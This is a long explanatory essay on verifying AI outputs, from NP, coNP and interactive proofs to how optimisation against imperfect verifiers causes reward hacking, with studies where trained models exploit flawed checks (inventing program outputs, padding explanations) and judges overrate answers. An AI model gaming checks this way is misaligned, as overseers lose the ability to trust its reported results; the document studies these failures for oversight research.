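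The construction is correct but saves no work, since the verifier repeats everything the generator did. Kosoy called this part trivial, as it amounts to the fact that P lies inside NP. The substantial claim is that for some problems, and arguably for many, checking is feasible in some proof system while producing is infeasible in all of them. That claim is about what somebody could check with the best certificates. It does not guarantee that a particular generator will supply such a certificate, or that a particular buyer knows how to ask for it.

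### Numbers with exactly two prime factors

In the subset-sum problem, someone else fixes the numbers and the target before the generator starts. In the halting example, the generator chooses its own program and so partly decides how hard the verifier's job will be. An AI system asked for software or a research plan has the same freedom.

Semiprimes make this easier to see than halting programs do, because nothing about them is undecidable. A semiprime is the product of exactly two primes. You can make one by multiplying two primes, but you more or less have to factor a number to recognise it as a semiprime without help. One of the numbers 8,633 and 9,367 is a semiprime and the other has three prime factors, and most people would need a while to work out which is which. With numbers hundreds of digits long, even a computer couldn't tell in practice.

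The difficulty disappears if the generator supplies the factors. Since 8,633 is 89 × 97 and 9,367 is 17 × 19 × 29, a verifier can settle both cases by multiplying the factors and testing that each is prime, which computers can do quickly even for very large numbers. Whoever made the semiprime already has its factors and can supply them as a certificate with no extra work, and nobody can forge a certificate for a number that isn't a semiprime. Requiring the factors therefore makes checking easier than producing, even though checking a bare number is harder.

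Some work doesn't produce evidence as easy to check as a pair of factors. An accountant can hand over the receipts behind a total, and the client can add them up. But a doctor with a sound hunch about a patient may have no working to show, and a dishonest adviser can supply working that has little to do with how they reached their advice.

### Finding a flaw and showing that there is none

If no selection of the 60 numbers reaches the target, your friend can sometimes prove it with a short argument. For example, if all the numbers are even and the target is odd, she only needs to point this out. But for subset-sum in general, nobody knows a kind of certificate that is always short and always proves that no selection works.

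coNP is the class of problems in which every "no" answer has a short certificate. Complexity theorists generally think that NP and coNP are different. If they are, no NP-complete problem has short certificates for all its "no" answers. Cook explains that NP and coNP are different exactly when no formal proof system has short proofs for every tautology (a logical formula that is true whatever the values of its variables).

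The difference comes from the words "there is" and "for every". "This code has a flaw" means that there is an input on which the code does the wrong thing. That input is a certificate, because anyone can run the code on it and watch it fail. "This code has no flaw" is a claim about every input, and even a program that reads a single 64-bit number has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ of them. If only one triggers a hidden fault, a billion random tests have about one chance in 18 billion of finding it, but whoever planted the fault can demonstrate it in a second.

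"This is the best solution" is also a claim about every alternative. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* describes a route through 24,978 places in Sweden that Keld Helsgaun found in March 2003. Anyone with the map data could confirm its length of 855,597 units. By June, researchers had shown that no route could be shorter than 855,528 units, but they needed until May 2004, and the equivalent of about 85 years of work by one computer, to prove that Helsgaun's route was the shortest.

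Some problems have short certificates for claims of this type. John D. Cook mentions linear programming, where finding the best plan may take a powerful computer but a phone can confirm that it is the best. Suppose a workshop has 10 hours of sawing time and 8 hours of painting time. A table takes 2 hours of sawing and 1 of painting, and a chair takes 1 hour of sawing and 2 of painting. The workshop can make six items, 4 tables and 2 chairs. We can confirm that no plan makes more without checking every plan, because each item takes 3 hours of labour and only 18 hours are available. Similarly, the factorisation 89 × 97 proves that 8,633 has no divisor between 1 and 50, since both factors are primes larger than 50. Short certificates like these depend on the structure of the problem, and an arbitrary piece of software may not have any such structure.

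Wentworth and his commenters disagreed about how much the asymmetry matters for delegation. Wentworth argued that reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because reviewers don't have to catch every problem. If missing one carried a death sentence, almost nobody would feel competent to review. The commenter who had suggested sending programs back replied that nobody would be competent to write a paper either if including an error carried a death sentence. He accepted that it is extremely hard to tell whether code has a security flaw, because an attacker can hide a single flaw anywhere and a defender has to check everything. But a correct report of a flaw is usually easy to confirm, so people could use AI systems to search for flaws and then check what they report. Proposals to oversee AI with critics and debates build on this idea.

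He had also looked at entries to a contest for code that hides malicious behaviour, and found that lay people could recognise the trick fairly quickly once someone pointed it out. He asked for an example where they could not. Wentworth answered that people would mostly fail to notice such examples even if they were common, so the lack of known examples was weak evidence. The commenter thought this could be tested, because someone who claims to have found a software vulnerability can prove it by attacking the system.

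The contest is decent evidence that people can understand a flaw after someone has found it, at least in code, but weaker evidence about whether anyone will find it. Another participant noted that repeatedly fixing the problems an AI system reports never assures people that no problems remain. A long search that finds nothing is reassuring only if the searcher can find flaws of that kind and has no reason to hide them.

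### The best refrigerator

All the problems so far, even the unsolvable one, have an exact statement, but choosing a refrigerator does not. Wentworth's household examples in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* can make checking a refrigerator sound like a very hard computing problem, somewhere beyond NP. A commenter on his halting argument thought this confused two meanings of the word "problem".

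The commenter's contrast was with #SAT, which asks how many combinations of true and false satisfy a logical formula. Most experts believe that a proposed count has no short certificate of the ordinary kind. Yet anyone can find the right count by trying every combination and tallying the ones that satisfy the formula. This would take far too long to be practical for a large formula, but the right answer is well defined. Nobody can describe any procedure, however slow, that finds the refrigerator that best serves a buyer's long-term values. If somebody could write a quick program that calculated a refrigerator's true value to the buyer from its description, the task would be easy, because the shop could run the program on every model in stock and sell the buyer the one with the highest value.

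So complexity theory is of little help with refrigerators, because we lack a specification. In practice, the shop would write a program to score capacity, noise and electricity use, and could find the highest scorer in a fraction of a second. But the score would be a proxy, and manufacturers could raise it in ways that did nothing for the buyer.

Writing the specification doesn't always make checking easy, either. Young (2026), in *NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification*, formalises the question of whether an AI system has correctly interpreted the rules that are supposed to govern it. Young proves that it is NP-complete to decide whether a statement accurately describes its own meaning within a given framework of interpretation. A correct "yes" would have a short certificate, but unless P = NP, no fast method can find the answer without one in every case. The proof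 also assumes that somebody has already written down the framework, and for most human rules, writing it down is the hard part.

### A weak verifier and a powerful prover

A certificate is a single message that the verifier reads. In an interactive proof, the verifier also asks questions, which greatly extends what it can check. Suppose you are colour-blind and a friend tells you that two balls, which look identical to you, have different colours. You hold them behind your back, toss a coin to decide whether to swap them, then bring them out and ask her whether you did. If the colours differ, she will be right every time, but if they don't, she can only guess. A liar has about one chance in a million of answering correctly in all of 20 rounds. Greater intelligence wouldn't help her, as long as she can't see the coin.

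Completeness now means that an honest prover can convince the verifier of any true claim. Soundness means that any prover, however powerful, has only a small probability of getting a false claim accepted, and the verifier can reduce that probability by asking more questions. IP is the class of problems that have such a protocol, where the verifier runs in polynomial time and can toss coins.

In 1990, Adi Shamir proved that IP = PSPACE, where PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. PSPACE contains both NP and coNP. It also contains questions about games of limited length, such as whether the first player can force a win whatever the opponent does. One participant in the halting discussion suggested that deciding whether a series of actions is the first half of a plan to take over the world is more like one of these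 game questions than like a problem in NP.

Shamir built on a protocol for checking counts. For example, a prover might claim that the formula "x or y" is true for three of the four combinations of true and false. The verifier could check four combinations without help, but a formula with 100 variables has about 10³⁰.

1. Both sides turn the formula into arithmetic. With 1 for true and 0 for false, "x or y" becomes g(x, y) = x + y − xy. Adding up g over all four combinations gives the count, 3.
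2. The prover adds up over y only and leaves x open, which gives g(x, 0) + g(x, 1) = x + 1. The verifier puts in 0 and 1 for x, gets 1 + 2 = 3, and sees that this agrees with the claim.
3. The verifier picks a random number for x, say 5, for which the prover's expression gives 6. The prover must now send g(5, y), which is 5 − 4y. Putting in 0 and 1 for y gives 5 + 1 = 6, as it should.
4. The verifier picks a random number for y, say 7, and works out g(5, 7) directly from the formula. The result is −23, and so is 5 − 4 × 7, so the verifier accepts.

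Now suppose the prover claims that the count is 4. It needs a false expression that adds up to 4 in the second step, such as 2x + 1. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the false line will almost certainly differ from the true one at a random number. At x = 5, for example, the false line gives 11 and the true one gives 6. The prover then has to justify 11 with another false line, which will almost certainly be wrong at the next random number too, and the verifier's own calculation at the end reveals the mismatch. In the real protocol, both sides calculate with remainders after division by a large prime. If the prime is about a billion, the probability that a false claim goes undetected in this example is at most about two in a billion.

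With 100 variables, the protocol takes about 100 rounds, and the verifier never goes through the 10³⁰ combinations. Even a weak verifier will almost never accept a false claim from a brilliant, dishonest prover. This is the best mathematical support for the hope that people could check the work of systems far more capable than themselves.

The theorem has demanding conditions, however. The claim must be formal, because the verifier needs an expression such as g in which to substitute numbers, and there is no obvious expression of this kind for whether an essay is fair. The prover must also commit to each answer before it receives the next random number. An honest prover may have to do an enormous amount of work, since the theorem limits only the verifier's effort. An AI system that reaches a true answer by some shortcut might therefore be unable to complete the protocol to prove it.

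### Which AI outputs can have such a check

In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Anthropic's model Claude. The hypothesis is a claim about all of the infinitely many zeros of a certain function, so testing examples could never prove it. Alpöge published the proof as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each logical step. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof within a day, although no human yet fully understood it. Infobae's *Un matemático de Anthropic usó Claude para demostrar la hipótesis de Riemann* (2026) adds that dozens of people ran the check themselves. A mathematician preparing a 265-page guide to the proof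 acknowledged that a central part of the argument still relied on the code.

People could accept the result without trusting Claude or following its reasoning. A formal statement existed before the work began, the generator supplied a complete certificate, and programs checked that certificate without relying on the generator. Two independent tools also confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code matched the library's accepted statement of the Riemann hypothesis. This step was essential because a valid proof of a subtly different statement would also have passed the logical check, and faulty statements do occur in practice.

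Other AI outputs can have this protection to the extent that their goals can be stated formally. A model that writes a sorting program can also write a proof that the program sorts every list correctly. A customer who accepts only programs with such proofs will reject some good ones, but no amount of training will get a program that fails to sort past the proof checker. The proof doesn't cover whether the program leaks the customer's data unless the specification also covers that.

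A reader of a long report on an open question may be able to check its arithmetic and quotations exactly. But there is no agreed way to state formally that the report weighs the evidence fairly and leaves out nothing important, and the claim that it leaves out nothing important covers every possible omission. Exact checks on the arithmetic and quotations don't establish either claim, so a generator rewarded for the whole report could pass them all and still mislead the reader.

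After the Riemann result, Infobae quoted the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who argued that progress in areas where evaluation is automatic does not carry over to tasks that need real-world experiments. A drug company can state its goal quite precisely, for instance that a treatment should halve the death rate from a disease within five years. But it has no certificate for a new molecule that would let a regulator confirm this without giving the drug to patients and waiting.

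## What optimisation does to an imperfect verifier

A proof checker accepts no false proofs, but most verifiers accept some wrong answers. Suppose a verifier accepts 95% of correct answers and 2% of wrong ones. The probability that an accepted answer is correct also depends on how often the generator is right.

### What a pass is worth

If a generator that answers correctly one time in five produces 100,000 answers, 20,000 are correct and 80,000 are wrong. The verifier accepts 19,000 of the correct answers and 1,600 of the wrong ones, so about 92% of the 20,600 accepted answers are correct.

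Call the generator's success rate p, the acceptance rate for correct answers a, and the acceptance rate for wrong answers b. Then

share of accepted answers that are correct = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

With a = 0.95 and b = 0.02, harder tasks give these results for every 100,000 answers:

| Success rate p | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19,000 | 1,600 | 92% |
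| 1% | 950 | 1,980 | 32% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 1,998 | 5% |

The verifier is equally accurate in every row. On the hardest task, there are so many wrong answers that the 2% that pass far outnumber the correct ones. Doctors face the same problem when screening for a rare disease, because most positive results come from healthy people. A pass is therefore least trustworthy on the hardest tasks, where people have the most reason to want help.

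The formula is simpler in terms of odds, because a pass multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by a/b, which is 47.5 here. For a pass at p = 0.1% to be as reliable as one at p = 20%, the verifier could accept only about one in 12,500 wrong answers. Accepting every correct answer would raise the multiplier only to 50.

The table also assumes that b doesn't depend on what produces the answers, but it may. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, cites a case in which the share of wrong answers a verifier rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the generator got stronger.

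### Resampling until something passes

If a generator usually fails, the system can keep drawing answers until the verifier accepts one. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) explains why this cannot make up for an imperfect verifier. Each new answer faces the same check, so the one that finally passes is a typical accepted answer. Its chance of being correct is the share given by the formula, however many answers were rejected before it.

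A larger budget only makes it more likely that something passes. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact result. Let s be the probability that a single answer passes, s = pa + (1 − p)b. After N independent draws, the probability of ending up with a correct answer is

(pa/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ).

On the task with a 1% success rate, this gives about 8% after 10 draws, 31% after 100 and 32% after 1,000. The chance that at least one of the answers is correct rises from 10% to 63% to almost 100%. After 1,000 draws, a correct answer is nearly always among them, but the verifier can't distinguish it from the wrong answers that also passed. With 10 draws, the system does nearly as well as it would with a perfect verifier, so a small trial gives little indication of the ceiling.

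Stroebl and colleagues looked for this ceiling in two sets of short programming exercises, HumanEval and MBPP. They used the few unit tests that come with each exercise as the verifier, and judged whether solutions were actually correct with much larger sets of tests that other researchers had written for the same exercises. They collected at least 200 solutions per HumanEval exercise from each model, and 50 per MBPP exercise. One exercise asked for a function that returns the positive numbers in a list. A model wrote a function that also cut off anything after the decimal point, and this passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

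Solutions that passed the original tests were wrong more often when they came from weaker models. The acceptance formula would predict this even if the tests were equally strict for every model, because weaker models have a lower p. Even with unlimited retries, several of the models could not have matched the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o, then a leading model.

Retrying can even do harm if wrong answers carry a penalty. Stroebl and colleagues gave a correct solution a value of 1 and subtracted 4 for a wrong solution that passed the verifier. With those values, the best policy for all four models they compared was to stop after at most five attempts, even if computation was free. Each rejection is evidence that the task is hard, and a solution that passes on a hard task is more likely to be wrong.

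Their simple model of this effect uses figures measured for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open language model. In it, 58% of the exercises are easy, with a success rate of 87%, and the rest are hard, with a success rate of 13%. The tests accept all correct solutions and a quarter of the wrong ones. A solution that passes on the first attempt is correct about 84% of the time. After two rejections, the chance that the exercise is easy has dropped to about 3%, so a solution that passes on the third attempt has only a 42% chance of being correct.

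These results come from short exercises and 2024 models, so the specific numbers are weak evidence about current systems. But the ceiling follows from arithmetic and applies to any generator whose verifier accepts some wrong answers.

### More judges and stricter thresholds

Taking a majority vote among several judges helps if they make independent mistakes, but Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems fooled at least six of eight language-model judges. Suppose that nine wrong answers in ten never fool any judge, and the tenth fools each judge 60% of the time. A single judge then accepts 6% of wrong answers, while a large panel accepts close to 10%, because the tenth answer nearly always fools a majority. If each judge accepts 90% of correct answers, the panel accepts nearly all of them, so the multiplier a/b falls from 15 to 10.

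Iyengar proves that a majority vote lowers the ceiling exactly when it increases b by a larger factor than it increases a. Real judges met this condition on those mathematics problems but not on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

Another remedy is to make the verifier stricter. Many verifiers score each answer and pass those that reach a chosen threshold. Raising the threshold reduces both a and b, and plotting one against the other gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. In *ROC-n-reroll*, Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove that the accuracy of resampling on a given question depends only on the generator's success rate and this curve.

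A stricter threshold helps as long as it increases a/b. If a/b levels off at 47.5, no threshold gets accuracy above 32% on the task with a 1% success rate. If some correct answers score higher than every wrong one, a strict enough threshold gives perfect accuracy. The ceiling therefore depends on how many of the verifier's highest-scoring answers are wrong.

Small trials reveal very little about those answers, because accuracy at a lenient threshold depends on how well the verifier filters out obviously bad work, at the other end of the ROC curve. *ROC-n-reroll*, a peer-reviewed ICLR paper, proves that results up to any given compute budget can fit both a verifier that eventually reaches 100% accuracy and one whose accuracy eventually falls to zero. If the ROC curve has the usual concave shape, the second verifier's accuracy levels off instead of falling. On one school mathematics question,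 Dorner and colleagues found that different verifiers gave similar accuracy with few samples and very different accuracy with many.

### Picking the highest score

With best-of-n sampling, the system skips the threshold and keeps the answer with the highest score. How much this improves the true quality depends on how closely the score tracks it. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, derive the answer for the simplest case, in which quality and score both follow normal distributions with a correlation r. Put both on a scale with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Then

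quality = r × score + noise,

where the noise is unrelated to the score. Choosing the highest score doesn't favour high or low noise, so the noise in the winning answer averages zero. The expected quality of the winner is therefore r times the expected highest score.

The highest of 100 scores is about 2.5 on average, and the highest of 1,000 is about 3.2. If r = 0.5, the expected quality of the winner is 1.25 with 100 answers and 1.6 with 1,000. Picking the highest-scoring of 10 answers gives an average quality of 1.54 if r = 1, while matching that with r = 0.5 takes nearly 600 answers. But more selection never lowers the expected quality in this model, which is an example of regressional Goodhart.

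The result changes if large errors are more common than a normal distribution allows. Suppose quality follows a standard normal distribution and the score equals quality plus an unrelated error. The error is usually tiny, but it exceeds 3 in one answer in 1,000, and errors twice as large are only eight times rarer. An error above 6 then occurs once in 8,000 answers, while quality above 6 occurs about once in a billion. In nearly every answer that scores above 6, most of the score is therefore error.

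Choosing the best of 10 answers still works well here, because a large error is unlikely to turn up, and the winner has an expected quality of about 1.5. With 300,000 answers, the highest score is typically around 20, and answers scoring above that have an expected quality of only about 0.15, hardly better than an answer chosen at random. Statisticians call an error distribution like this heavy-tailed. It is worse than normal error because, with enough candidates, a few have errors so large that they score higher than even the best answers. Iyengar's analysis leads to the same point for answers that are simply right or wrong. As the number of candidates grows, the winner's chance of being correct approaches the share of correct answers among those with the very highest scores.

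In an early and influential study, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton optimised against a fixed learned reward model. As Reddy and Karmakar recount, the model's score kept rising while the true reward peaked and then fell. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) points out that the "true" reward came from another learned model, so the study showed one model's judgement diverging from another's.

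Reddy and Karmakar reproduced the pattern in a setting where a computer could calculate the true reward. Each hidden target was a four-step program built from six instructions, such as "add 1" and "square". A candidate's true reward was the fraction of eight test inputs for which it gave the right output. The imperfect verifier was a simple statistical formula that counted instructions and pairs of instructions, without running the program. With one candidate, the average true reward was 0.079. Selecting by running the programs raised it steadily to 0.831 with 2,048 candidates. Selecting by the formula raised it until about 512 candidates, after which it fell to 0.104, even though the winner's score on the formula kept increasing.

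In a larger programming language, the true reward levelled off instead of collapsing, so the fall isn't inevitable. Correlation was also a poor guide to how well selection works outside the normal model. Some language-model judges had a correlation of only about 0.12 with the truth, yet using them to choose among 32 answers gave 74% of the true reward a perfect verifier would have achieved. Their scores were a poor fit overall, but they ranked the best answers well.

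The experiments also included a language model prompted to write answers that would deceive the judge, but its answers did not raise the judge's scores. When Reddy and Karmakar instead searched through ordinary, honest answers for ones that the judge overrated, they found gaps of 0.53 between score and truth. Selecting among answers can therefore turn up a verifier's mistakes even when none of the answers was written to fool it.

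### Random errors mostly slow training

Training uses the verifier's verdicts differently, because it averages over a very large number of them. A correct answer that passes with probability a earns an average reward of a, and a wrong answer earns an average of b. Methods such as the one used for R1-Zero subtract the average reward of a group of answers, so only the difference between a and b drives learning. Gupta and Joshi give this difference as

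J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate.

The false positive rate is b and the false negative rate is 1 − a, so J is a − b. For the verifier with a = 0.95 and b = 0.02, J is 0.93, and training should go at about 93% of its normal speed. (Dividing by the group's standard deviation, as R1-Zero's method does, adds another factor.) If the verifier wrongly accepts 30% of wrong answers and wrongly rejects 30% of correct ones, J is 0.4, and the model learns more slowly but still improves. At J = 0 the verdicts carry no information, and when J is negative, training on them pushes the model towards wrong answers.

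This is consistent with the acceptance formula. On a task with a 0.1% success rate, 95% of the accepted answers are wrong even though J is still 0.93, but random errors don't favour any particular wrong answer. If the model repeats a wrong answer that happened to pass, it will pass again only 1 time in 50, while a correct answer will pass 19 times in 20. Over many repetitions, training therefore rewards the correct answer far more. Someone who uses a single accepted answer doesn't benefit from this averaging. Training on such a hard task would still be slow, because the model seldom produces correct answers.

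Experiments broadly support this. In one that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers trained Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-7B with the rewards reversed on 40% of the questions. Its accuracy on a mathematics benchmark rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when the rewards were correct. But J doesn't explain everything. Under the same method, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were reversed, although J was 0.4. Another study found that reversing 10% of individual verdicts lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points. At equal values of J, accepting wrong answers did more damage than rejecting correct ones.

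### Errors that a model can learn to make

The averaging argument fails if the same wrong answer passes every time. A test suite that doesn't include an empty list will always accept a program that crashes only on empty lists. This kind of verifier error is exploitable because it depends on a feature of the answer, which a model can learn to produce.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) introduced such errors deliberately to see how they affected training. The task was decimal arithmetic, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where a program can check every answer exactly. They altered the program to accept certain wrong answers or reject certain correct ones, then trained two small open models, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B, against the altered version. They measured true accuracy with the original program throughout.

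Moderate random errors in the verifier delayed learning but had little effect on the models' final performance. Altering the verifier to reject correct answers written in a common mathematical layout had a similar effect. The models stopped using that layout and then caught up.

Wrongly accepted answers had more varied effects. One version of the check accepted any answer close enough to the right one. By about step 50, nearly every answer passed, so the check gave the model little information about which answers were better, and accuracy stalled. Another version accepted any answer that contained a certain word. According to Gupta and Joshi's survey, accuracy levelled off at 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and fell to 0.6% when it was "python", compared with 85.6% when the model was trained with the correct check.

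The two words had such different effects because they came with different habits. A model rewarded for "Certainly" put the word at the start and then did mostly ordinary working. A model rewarded for "python" began to write what looked like a computer program, followed by an invented output. For the sum above, it gave −33.054, when the right answer is 79.637. Each invented output earned full reward, so training strengthened the habit until hardly any real arithmetic remained.

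How much accuracy fell depended on how often the trigger appeared at the start of training and how much extra reward it earned. When an error passed only half the time, the models didn't learn to exploit it. The overall error rate at the start was a poor predictor of the outcome. Training could collapse even when very few wrong answers passed initially. It could also collapse with a check that was too lenient on one side of the right answer, but only stall with one that was too lenient on both sides and made strictly more errors.

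These were small models doing one kind of sum, and the researchers chose triggers that were easy to study. The results show what an exploitable error can do, but they don't measure how often ordinary verifiers contain one. Gupta and Joshi do report a collapse without a planted trigger, in which a model trained against a language-model judge ended up writing "Thought Process:" in 94% of its outputs.

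### When reward rises and correctness falls

In one respect, training has the same ceiling as resampling. Dorner and colleagues prove that as the penalty for drifting from the starting model approaches zero, the best possible model comes to produce accepted answers in the same proportions as resampling would. Actual training can do worse, because once the penalty is gone, any mixture of accepted answers earns full reward, even if every answer in it is wrong.

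Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when training moves towards such a mixture. Let A be the probability that the verifier accepts an answer, which is also the average reward, and let h be the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If the verifier accepts every correct answer, as they assume, then the probability of a correct answer is A(1 − h). Training always increases A in their model, but h can go either way. Correctness falls when

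A × (rate of increase of h) > (1 − h) × (rate of increase of A).

The left side is how much the probability of a correct answer falls because errors make up more of the accepted answers, and the right side is how much it rises because more answers pass. For example, if A rises from 50% to 60% while h rises from 30% to 45%, the reward rises by ten percentage points, but the probability of a correct answer falls from 35% to 33%.

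Whether h increases at all depends on how the three groups of answers are related inside the model. Write G for correct answers, H for accepted errors and N for rejected answers, and let g, e and n be the directions in which the model's parameters would have to change to make each group more likely. Then h grows exactly when

(e − g)·(g − n) + h|e − g|² > 0.

The first term, which Moya and colleagues call leakage, is positive when the change that favours correct answers over rejected ones also favours accepted errors over correct answers. Suppose correct answers tend to be shorter than rejected ones, and accepted errors are shorter still. A push towards brevity then favours the accepted errors most. The second term is never negative, and with the directions held fixed, it increases with h. Accepted errors contribute to the reward in proportion to how common they are, so an increase in them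 tends to lead to further increases.

In simulations of a simple learning problem, the outcome depended on what share of the accepted answers were wrong at the start. At 10%, reward and correctness rose together. At 30%, correctness rose for a while and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the beginning.

A developer watching a training run would like to know which of these is happening. Moya and colleagues prove that the training record can't settle it, even if the record includes every question, answer, verdict, parameter and gradient. The argument compares two possible situations:

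1. In one, every answer that the verifier accepts is correct.
2. In the other, some of those accepted answers are wrong.
3. The verifier gives the same verdicts in both, so training proceeds identically and leaves the same record.
4. Any alarm based only on the record therefore goes off equally often in both.

Similar arguments prove two further limits. Even if developers know that some accepted answers are errors, no method based on the record is guaranteed to identify them. Also, no automatic correction based on the record is guaranteed to make errors less common without making correct answers less common. In another situation that fits the same record, the correct answers and the errors could be swapped, and the correction would then suppress the correct answers.

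These theorems assume that the verdicts are the only information about correctness. A programmer who reads the answers may notice that a program memorised the test cases, but that judgement relies on an understanding of the task, which the verdicts don't contain. So a rising reward curve is no evidence that the verifier is sound.

### Correcting the training with audits

Moya and colleagues get the missing information from audits, which reliably check whether an accepted answer is correct. They then add an extra push to training, away from the errors that audits have found. On its own, this push could also suppress correct answers that resemble the errors, so they remove the part of it that would change how fast the acceptance rate grows. If the remaining push makes accepted errors less likely, it must make correct answers more likely by the same amount, because the two together make up the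 accepted answers.

They prove that errors become less common and correct answers more common if the correction discourages errors more strongly than the verifier's reward encourages them. The proof requires the audits to cover every error that the model might produce and the verifier would accept, which developers could seldom achieve.

The method did well in a test with incomplete audits. The researchers trained Qwen2-0.5B, a very small language model, to replace the digits in a sequence by given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each question included a hint that was wrong except for those two digits, so copying it always passed the check but gave a wrong answer. After 20 rounds of ordinary training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct. Accuracy was 97.2% with audits of every accepted answer and 95.2% with audits of a random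 quarter of them.

The errors in this task came from one obvious shortcut, so a modest sample of audits was enough to reveal it. Rarer and more varied errors would be harder to catch this way. The audits were also perfectly accurate, and they took almost no effort because the task was artificial. If half of R1-Zero's five million training answers had passed, auditing a quarter of those would have required more than 600,000 careful checks. Audits on that scale would bring back much of the work that the verifier was meant to save.

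Reddy and Karmakar found further evidence that occasional reliable checks can help. They trained a language model to write code against a fixed learned reward model. The score from the reward model rose while the true reward, measured by running the code, fell by 90%. When they continually updated the reward model with a 10% stream of results from running the code, the true reward ended up six times as high as with the fixed version. It was also higher than with a reward model updated at the same cost using a language model's judgements.

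### Testing a verifier before training

It would take fewer resources to find an exploitable verifier before training starts. Arunkumar and colleagues tried this in a setting where they could calculate the true quality of every answer. They used programs that decide whether an AI agent may take a certain action, such as sending data to an outside address. Each decision depended on ten features of the situation, which gave 124,416 possible situations, few enough for a computer to check them all.

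The model had to explain a decision by naming the features responsible for it. The explanation's true score, called faithfulness, fell if it left out a decisive feature or added an irrelevant one. The researchers built seven flawed verifiers, modelled on shortcuts people take in practice. One checked only whether the named features were enough to determine the decision. This is a reasonable test, but naming more features can never lower the score it gives.

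During training, the model learned to exploit this flaw. A typical explanation late in training named eight features when only three mattered. A score that averages completeness and relevance gives such an explanation about 0.55, while the flawed verifier gives it full marks. On 96 test cases from decision programs that the model had not seen in training, the flawed verifier's average score reached 0.940, while true faithfulness fell from 0.731 to 0.667. When the researchers trained the same model against the exact score, faithfulness rose to an average of 0.871 over two runs, so the model was capable of improving and the flawed verifier had caused the decline.

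A verifier that checked only whether the explanation stated the right decision failed differently. Almost every explanation did, so the model learned nothing in 137 of the 150 training steps. Random errors in reading the named features weakened the training, but using a language-model judge did not harm it.

Before any training, Arunkumar and colleagues measured how often each verifier preferred the worse of two prepared explanations. The verifier that checked only the decision did so about half the time, no better than chance, and the one that was exploited did so 21% of the time. They also recorded whether each verifier tended to score explanations too high. Together with a short trial run, these measurements predicted which kind of failure would follow. This goes beyond Egashira and colleagues' finding that error rates predict little, because Arunkumar and colleagues measured the errors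 that change which answer wins.

The evidence for the prediction is limited. The models had about 4 billion parameters, and the researchers used a single training method. In all ten further runs with the exploited verifier, training reduced faithfulness compared with the exact score, and in seven the difference exceeded two standard errors. But the size of the difference varied between set-ups, and the researchers' five preregistered explanations for this variation all failed. The paper is a preprint, like the work of Egashira and colleagues. The test also requires knowing the true quality of the prepared explanations, which a program measured here by examining every possible situation.

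## Tests, judges and proofs that accept wrong answers

Egashira and colleagues deliberately put faults into a verifier to see how they would affect training. Verifiers in everyday use have unintended faults, many of which researchers have measured. These faults can make a verifier reject a correct answer, which wastes good work and mostly slows training, or accept an incorrect one, which rewards bad work. Wrong acceptances matter most for Goodhart's law, but reports that a check is "broken" often count both kinds of error together.

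### Answer matchers and answer keys

An answer matcher extracts the final answer from a response and compares it with a stored one. A matcher that compares characters will reject 0.5 if the stored answer is 1/2, while one that converts both to numbers will accept it.

Most errors by rule-based matchers are rejections of correct answers. Gupta and Joshi report that when these matchers accept an answer to a mathematics problem, it is correct at least 99% of the time. But they accept only 86% to 93% of correct answers on average, and only 35% to 58% on general science questions. In an audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct, and they had usually been rejected because of differences in language, formatting or notation. Acceptance also depends on the settings. Four configurations of widely used matchers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten answers, all of them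 mathematically identical to the stored ones.

Wrong acceptances are rarer but do occur. One matcher accepted answers that were off by one whenever the right number was 10,000 or more. This hardly affects its overall error rate, but a model could learn to exploit it. Matchers also don't check the working, so they pass right answers that come from faulty reasoning, which is an error only if the developer also wanted sound reasoning.

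The stored answer can be wrong. FrontierMath is a benchmark of hundreds of original problems, most of which would take a specialist hours or days to solve. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. An update on 12 June addressed errors in 42% of the problems and left 338 problems in the set, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). All models' scores rose and their ranking stayed broadly the same, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a summary of Epoch's announcements. The rise suggests that most of the errors had caused correct answers to be marked wrong, because fixing a key that accepted wrong answers would lower scores.

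### Unit tests

A unit test runs a program on chosen inputs and checks what it does. Tests pass wrong programs when they don't expose the faults, and they can also fail correct programs by requiring something the task never mentioned.

Both errors occur in SWE-bench, a family of benchmarks built from real problem reports in open-source software projects. An AI agent receives a report and the project's code, and writes a change to the code, called a patch. The patch is accepted if it passes tests that programmers wrote only to check the original human fix. The agent can't see these tests.

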